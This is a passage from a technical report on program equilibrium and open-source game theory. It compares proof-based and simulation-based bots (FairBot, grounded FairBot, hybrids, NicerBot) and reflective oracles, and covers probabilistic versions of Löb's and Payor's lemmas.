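When simulation reveals only probabilities, Bob can submit a robot that cooperates five times out of six. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, lending to this robot is just worthwhile, but her gain doesn't cover the simulation's cost. She therefore has no reason to simulate, and in the only equilibrium she walks away. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation also fails to make both players better off in any game where the robot observes Alice's move before acting.

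Simulation can help if Alice has a safer way to lend. Suppose she can choose partial trust, where she and Bob each gain $10,000 if the robot cooperates and Bob takes $25,000 from her if it defects. The robot can't tell which option she has chosen. If it cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she prefers partial trust, which is worse for Bob. At 88%, full trust earns her nearly $6,000 on average, enough to cover a simulation that costs $2,000. Bob sometimes submits a robot that always defects, which gives her a reason to simulate, but if simulation is cheap enough, both still profit. Kovařík and colleagues find that simulation can also help when the players have to coordinate as well as trust each other.

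In the original lending game, Alice does badly partly because she can't commit. After simulating, she lends to any robot that is worth lending to, so Bob has no reason to offer more. In a program game she could, like the prover in the earlier trust game, commit to lending only to robots that are certain to cooperate.

### Provers that reach the same verdict

Programs that search for proofs can punish together without shared random numbers. The argument below is original and applies the earlier results about FairBots to the pirates.

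Let E be the statement that all three pirates are certain to cooperate. Suppose each program cooperates if it proves E, and otherwise hires a lawyer. If arithmetic proves E, every program finds the proof and cooperates, so □E → E. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves E, and each pirate gets 10.

If pirate 1 instead submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, or any probability above zero, E is false and has no proof. Pirates 2 and 3 both hire a lawyer, and pirate 1 gets 9. Pirates 2 and 3 read the same code and search for the same proof without using random numbers, so they always reach the same verdict. They don't have to predict what pirate 1 will do in this particular game.

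The verdict is fair only if the relevant statement is provable. If pirate 1 submits a program that always cooperates but is too complicated to verify, the others still act together to punish pirate 1, and everybody gets 9.

The punishers also need the same standards if each judges pirate 1 separately. Suppose pirate 2 tolerates a 5% chance of defection and pirate 3 tolerates only 1%. If pirate 1 defects 3% of the time, only pirate 3 hires a lawyer. Pirate 1 then gets 10.12 on average, while pirate 3 gets 8.73. Different limits on proof length can cause the same problem.

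Requiring a proof about all three pirates avoids this. If pirate 3 is going to hire a lawyer, pirate 2 can't prove that everyone is likely to cooperate, because it is false, so pirate 2 hires a lawyer too. The drawback is that the strictest program determines the outcome for everyone. If one pirate's limit on proof length is too low, all three payoffs can fall to 9.

The pirates' game is also easier than many others because the lawyers' punishment is the same whoever is at fault. When a punishment has to target the offender, a program needs to know more than that no proof of general cooperation exists. It may have to establish that another player is only punishing someone else, which can require a proof that the other player's search failed. Plain arithmetic can't provide that proof. And if a punishment requires several players to make the same random choice, they still need shared random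 numbers.

Oesterheld wrote in his 2022 note that no robust approach proposed by then, whether based on proofs or simulation, was enough to prove Tennenholtz's folk theorem for games with any number of players. Cooper and colleagues have since come close for simulators that share random numbers. Oesterheld said in the interview with Filan that he was "pretty sure" proof-based programs with shared randomness could achieve the full theorem too, but that no paper had proved it.

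## Can the two methods be combined, or replaced by prediction?

A prover and a simulator can cooperate even if their programmers have never heard of each other's method. The proof-based FairBot cooperates with the grounded FairBot by the earlier argument from Löb's theorem, and the grounded FairBot cooperates in return.

The argument doesn't depend on ε. Even a naive copier, which never halts against its own copy, cooperates with a FairBot whose proof limit is high enough. FairBot doesn't run its opponent, so the copier's single simulation ends. When ε = 0.05, a grounded FairBot runs 19 simulations on average against its own copy, but against FairBot it runs a prover at most once, though that run includes the prover's whole search.

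CIMCIC has an even easier task because it only has to prove "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates", which follows directly from the simulator's code without Löb's theorem. Oesterheld explains the compatibility by saying that playing against a grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy of oneself.

These arguments use one rule from each program. The prover cooperates if it finds its proof, and the simulator cooperates if its opponent is certain to cooperate. A programmer can combine the methods by writing one program that follows both rules, and that program can still cooperate with opponents of either kind.

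### Proof first, then simulation

In the interview, Filan liked the idea of using a proof if there is one and simulating otherwise. A simple hybrid would search for a proof that its opponent cooperates, cooperate if it finds one, and otherwise act as a grounded FairBot. The analysis below of this program and its variant is original to this report.

The hybrid punishes exactly as often as a plain grounded FairBot, though its proof search can save time. If the opponent defects with any probability q above zero, no proof of cooperation exists, so the hybrid uses simulation instead and defects with probability (1−ε)q.

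If the hybrid finds no proof of cooperation, it could then search for a proof that the opponent is certain to defect, and defect if it finds one. It would simulate only if both searches fail. The table shows how often each program defects when ε = 0.05.

| Program | Against DefectBot | Against a cooperator too complicated to verify | Against an opponent that defects 5% of the time | Against its copy, if the proof limit is too low |
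|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-based FairBot | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounded FairBot | 95% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Hybrid with one search | 95% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Hybrid with both searches | 100% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The hybrid with both searches never cooperates with an opponent when it can verify that the opponent defects, and it doesn't retaliate against cooperators it can't verify. An opponent that hides its defection in complicated code still gains a little, because the hybrid then cooperates with probability ε.

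The search for a proof of cooperation has to come first. Two copies that looked for a proof of defection first would both find one, as two CUPODs do. If only one of the programs searches in the wrong order, neither finds a proof from world 2 on in the chain of worlds. Both then simulate and cooperate, whereas two pure provers with the same mismatch would defect.

The hybrid also treats CUPOD better than FairBot does. Duclaux and colleagues have now solved the open problem of how FairBot and CUPOD play against each other when both have the same limit on proof length. In their proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns FairBot into CUPOD, so the two must play opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. A hybrid finds no proof either way, runs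 CUPOD, and copies its cooperation. It gets 3 points instead of 4, which is worse for a player who only wants points but better for one who wants to punish only defectors.

The main drawback of a hybrid is that it is slow. It has to finish a failed proof search before it can simulate, and every simulated copy repeats the search. If each failed search takes a minute, a chain of 20 runs takes 20 minutes. The search should therefore be small, perhaps a check of a few stored proofs.

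### Is a hybrid harder to verify?

A FairBot can prove that a hybrid cooperates without analysing the hybrid's simulations, because the proof uses only the rule that the hybrid cooperates if it finds a proof. But the hybrid's code is longer, and with Critch's example allowance of 6ℓ² characters for an opponent of length ℓ, doubling ℓ quadruples the allowance.

Proving that the hybrid punishes DefectBot, as PrudentBot requires, is harder because the prover has to show that the hybrid's search for a proof of cooperation fails. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a system can prove that a particular limited search fails, but the proof may itself exceed the limit. PrudentBot's added consistency axiom offers a shortcut. To prove that a plain grounded FairBot punishes DefectBot, the prover only has to follow the code.

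The pattern-recognizing compiler that Oesterheld suggested avoids this difficulty, because the program's text stays short and opponents don't have to analyse the compiler. Filan described a version that puts the patterns into the program instead. It cooperates at once if the opponent's text matches its own or that of a plain grounded FairBot, and otherwise proceeds as usual. He noted that an extra space would defeat the check, but here a failed match only slows the program down, whereas it makes the copy-checker defect. The match has to cover the whole program, because a defector could pass a check for a few familiar lines by including them.

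### Replacing the opponent's calls

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an attempt to avoid both long chains of simulations and difficult proofs. It calls a program "nice" if the program cooperates with any opponent it predicts will cooperate with it. The post's inspector replaces the opponent's calls to the inspector with "cooperate" and checks whether the edited program can still defect. A grounded FairBot passes easily because both of its branches return cooperation after the edit. The edit removes the difficult part of the proof, the loop through the opponent's reasoning about the inspector.

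An early version replaced too many calls. An opponent could run the inspector against DefectBot, cooperate if the inspector cooperated, and defect otherwise. The inspector defects against DefectBot, so this opponent always defects, but the edit made it look like a cooperator. The post therefore limits the replacement to calls about how the inspector treats the opponent itself.

Two inspectors still defect against each other, because neither contains a call that the other can replace. To fix this, an inspector could also replace its opponent's inspections of edited code with "cooperate". But an exploiter could then rewrite the inspector's code to "always defect", inspect the result, and defect in response. The inspector would replace that inspection with "cooperate", which would again hide the exploiter's defection.

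The other problem is BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for one second, copies the result, and defects if time runs out. After the edit, BudgetBot gets the answer "cooperate" immediately, so the inspector correctly classifies it as nice and cooperates. In the actual game, BudgetBot has to run the inspector's analysis, and if that takes more than a second, BudgetBot defects and gets 4, while the inspector gets 0.

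According to the post, BudgetBot can also run out of time against a grounded FairBot. But a grounded FairBot runs the unedited BudgetBot, so it can observe the defection and retaliate. The inspector edits its opponent, so it learns only what the opponent would do if the opponent believed the inspector would cooperate. To retaliate, the inspector needs to know what the opponent will do given its actual belief.

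A commenter suggested giving the programs a fixed number of computing steps, called gas, and deducting the steps used by each program's simulations from its own share. This would limit the running time, but a program that could read its remaining gas might be able to tell the actual game from a simulation.

### Asking an oracle

An ordinary program can't always compute how likely its opponent is to defect, because two programs that predicted each other perfectly could each do the opposite of what the other predicted. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this contradiction by letting programs ask an imaginary device, which answers some questions at random.

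A reflective oracle takes a number p and a program M, which may itself call the oracle. It returns yes if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

For example, suppose M queries an oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always answered yes, since M would never output 1, or if it always answered no, since M would always output 1. But if it answers yes half the time, M outputs 1 half the time, and both answers are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

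No computer can run a reflective oracle, but a computer can approximate one. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) notes that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means an algorithm can produce better and better estimates of the oracle's behaviour, but no one can know when the estimates are good enough. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses these oracles to let players reason about each other without an infinite regress.

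The oracle alone doesn't make anyone cooperate. Fallenstein and colleagues consider agents that use it to choose the action with the higher expected payoff, treating the other players' behaviour as fixed. These agents play a Nash equilibrium of the original game, in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they both defect. To retaliate, a program has to respond to the oracle's answer instead of just choosing the best action.

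The naive copier no longer has trouble halting, because it can ask the oracle instead of running its opponent. It can match the opponent's probability of cooperating by drawing a random threshold and cooperating if that probability exceeds the threshold. But if two copiers play each other, it would be consistent for both to cooperate with probability 0, 0.7 or 1. Filan therefore said that the naive approach could work with a reflective oracle, "depending on the reflective oracle".

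### NicerBot

Jessica Taylor's NicerBot reaches full cooperation by always being slightly more cooperative than its opponent. In one version, it adds ε to the opponent's probability of cooperating, up to a maximum of 1. In the other, it cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise matches the opponent's probability. The next table shows what two NicerBots with ε = 0.1 would do given different answers from the oracle.

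| Oracle's probability that each cooperates | If each adds ε | If each cooperates outright with probability ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 60% | 55% |
| 90% | 100% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the last row is consistent. Any lower answer would make both programs cooperate more often than the oracle predicted. Repeatedly feeding the results back into the rule would push the probabilities up to 100%, but the programs don't need to do this because the oracle's answer has to be consistent from the start.

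The two versions of NicerBot punish defection differently. If NicerBot adds ε to its probability of cooperating, its response function is p(q) = q − ε, or zero if q is below ε. An opponent can therefore defect with probability ε without being punished and get 3 + ε, so two copies of this NicerBot are not a program equilibrium. If NicerBot instead starts by cooperating with probability ε, its response function is (1−ε)q, the same as the grounded FairBot's, and two copies are an equilibrium for ε up to 2/3.

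A program with an oracle can also use other response functions, because it can determine q as precisely as it likes by asking a series of questions. In the trust game where one simulated run was too weak a deterrent, player 1 could keep the money with probability 2q, capped at 1, which is a strong enough deterrent for every q.

### What prediction loses

In *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, Scott Garrabrant argues that replacing proofs with probabilistic predictions removes an obstacle to agents trusting their own reasoning, but also the "Löbian handshake", the route to cooperation through Löb's theorem. He criticizes NicerBot because it is not a best response to itself, has no obvious counterpart to PrudentBot, and doesn't seem to come from a general decision theory. His description of NicerBot matches the version that adds ε, so the first criticism doesn't apply to the other version.

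The loss is easiest to see with thresholds. Suppose two programs each cooperate if, according to the oracle, the other cooperates with probability above 0.95, and otherwise defect. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent, and the definition of the oracle doesn't determine which one occurs. Two threshold provers, by contrast, always cooperate, because Löb's theorem guarantees that they find their proofs.

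Garrabrant's substitute gives each program a prediction, which is a string of the letters C for cooperation and D for defection. The first letter predicts the opponent's action, the second predicts the opponent's prediction of the program's action, and so on. To generate the strings, one program, chosen at random, starts with an empty prediction and picks an action. The other reads that action as its prediction and responds, and the two alternate forever. How often each string appears in the long run determines how likely each program is to receive it in the actual game.

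His ProbabilisticFairBot cooperates if its string is empty and otherwise copies the first letter, so two copies always cooperate. ProbabilisticPrudentBot also looks further along the string, which lets it test whether its opponent retaliates. These are the first seven actions when it starts:

| Opponent | Actions, in turn |
|---|---|
| Its own copy | D D C C C C C |
| ProbabilisticFairBot | D D C C C C C |
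| CooperateBot | D C C C D C D |

ProbabilisticPrudentBot opens with a defection. Its copy and ProbabilisticFairBot both defect in return, and mutual cooperation follows. CooperateBot doesn't defect in return, so ProbabilisticPrudentBot defects against it from the fifth action on. Garrabrant's design thus tests whether an opponent would retaliate against ProbabilisticPrudentBot itself, which PrudentBot could only approximate by using DefectBot.

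The proposal is fragile when programs make errors. If a program that would otherwise cooperate sometimes defects by accident, two ProbabilisticFairBots eventually defect, and each then copies the other forever. The string never ends, so they get no new start from which to recover, whereas the grounded FairBot's ε provides one.

Garrabrant called his post "very hand-waivey" and left several questions open, including how to extend the method to other games and connect it to reflective oracles. One commenter raised the more basic objection that real agents would have to produce the predictions themselves, and an opponent could copy if the string is finite but defect if it is infinite. To rule this out, each agent would have to prove that the other's program uses only a limited part of the string. This would require a Löbian handshake anyway, which the agents could use to cooperate directly.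 The objection seems strong unless a trusted third party supplies the predictions and limits how much of them the programs can read.

### Believing with high probability

Another approach keeps the logic but replaces "arithmetic proves P" with "P has a probability above c", where c is a fixed number such as 0.9. Löb's theorem no longer holds after this change. Its proof repeatedly infers b from a and "if a, then b". If both premises have a probability above 0.9, b is only guaranteed to have a probability above 0.8, and another such step lowers the guarantee to 0.7.

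Payor's lemma needs less. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, Abram Demski uses two assumptions:

- If the logic proves a, it proves that a has probability 1.
- If the logic proves "if a, then b", it proves that b is at least as probable as a.

Let B(x) mean that x has a probability above c. If the logic proves B(B(x) → x) → x, then it proves x. The proof has the same six lines as the original. The probability could have dropped only in the line that goes from x to the weaker statement "if B(x), then x", but that statement is at least as probable as x.

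Demski labelled the result "too good to be true?" and was not sure that his two assumptions were reasonable. A logic can trivially satisfy both assumptions by giving every statement probability 1. He suggested adding more axioms of probability to rule this out, but did not show that the whole set is consistent. Sentences that refer to their own probability, such as "this sentence has a probability below one half", could make the set inconsistent.

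In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Kumar (2023) tried to fill the gap with a consistent probabilistic logic by Christiano. He also let the members of a group have different thresholds, and argued that they all cooperate if the evidence exceeds the highest threshold. His proof assumes that a statement has probability 1 exactly when the logic proves it. Demski objected that this is false, because in Christiano's logic the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 1" must get probability 1, although it is neither true nor provable. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused", though he stood by some of its intuitions. As of May 2026, the LessWrong wiki page *Payor's Lemma* still described the probabilistic version as only a possibility.

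A commenter on Kumar's post considered members who will probably, but not certainly, cooperate when their condition holds. If each of three members does so with probability 0.9, all three cooperate with probability at least 0.7. Demski found it interesting that the argument still works when members are somewhat unreliable, but pointed out that it then proves only that the agents believe they will cooperate. Whether they actually cooperate depends on how good their probability estimates are.

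Even if the lemma holds, the resulting rule may not punish defectors. Each member cooperates if it believes the statement "if I believe that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates". If one player submits DefectBot, a member with accurate beliefs is certain that not everyone cooperates, and knows that it doesn't believe that everyone does. The statement is then true because its condition is false, so the member believes it and cooperates with DefectBot. (This argument is original, and uses one of the axioms Demski suggested adding, that a statement the logic disproves has probability zero.) The proof-based version avoids this because arithmetic can't prove that its own search for a proof fails.

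The same feature lets the members cooperate. If they all defected, each would be certain of it, and the rule would require them all to cooperate, so mutual defection is inconsistent. A simpler rule, "cooperate if you believe that everyone will", does punish DefectBot but makes mutual defection consistent again.

### Good beliefs instead of proofs

These results bear on Filan's view, which Oesterheld shares, that the proof-based programs stand for agents with good beliefs about each other. *Comparing Payor & Löb* shows that if provability were belief, Löb's theorem would mean that anyone who believes their belief in P is reliable already believes P. Good beliefs don't work that way, since somebody can trust their own judgement about whether it will rain tomorrow without believing that it will. Löb's theorem describes a limitation of formal proof, so one can't assume that accurate beliefs lead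 to cooperation the way proofs do.

For retaliation to work between agents that predict each other, they need a rule based on beliefs that makes mutual cooperation the only consistent outcome and still punishes defectors. NicerBot does this with a reflective oracle, but like the simulators, it relies on a small probability of cooperating outright rather than on anything like Löb's theorem. Nobody has yet shown that agents with limited computing power can predict each other well enough to do the same.

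Their beliefs may not have to be very accurate. Suppose an agent defects with the same probability that it assigns to its opponent's defection. The deterrence condition then only requires that this probability be at least a third (about 33 percentage points) higher for a constant defector than for a full cooperator. If the agent wrongly assigns cooperators a 20% probability of defecting, it can still deter defection if it assigns constant defectors a probability of about 53% or more.

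But the beliefs have to depend on what the opponent's program will do. Duclaux and colleagues' result on undetectable deviations implies that there has to be some evidence that only a cooperator can show. Reading the source code can provide this evidence, but a reputation or a shared developer might not.
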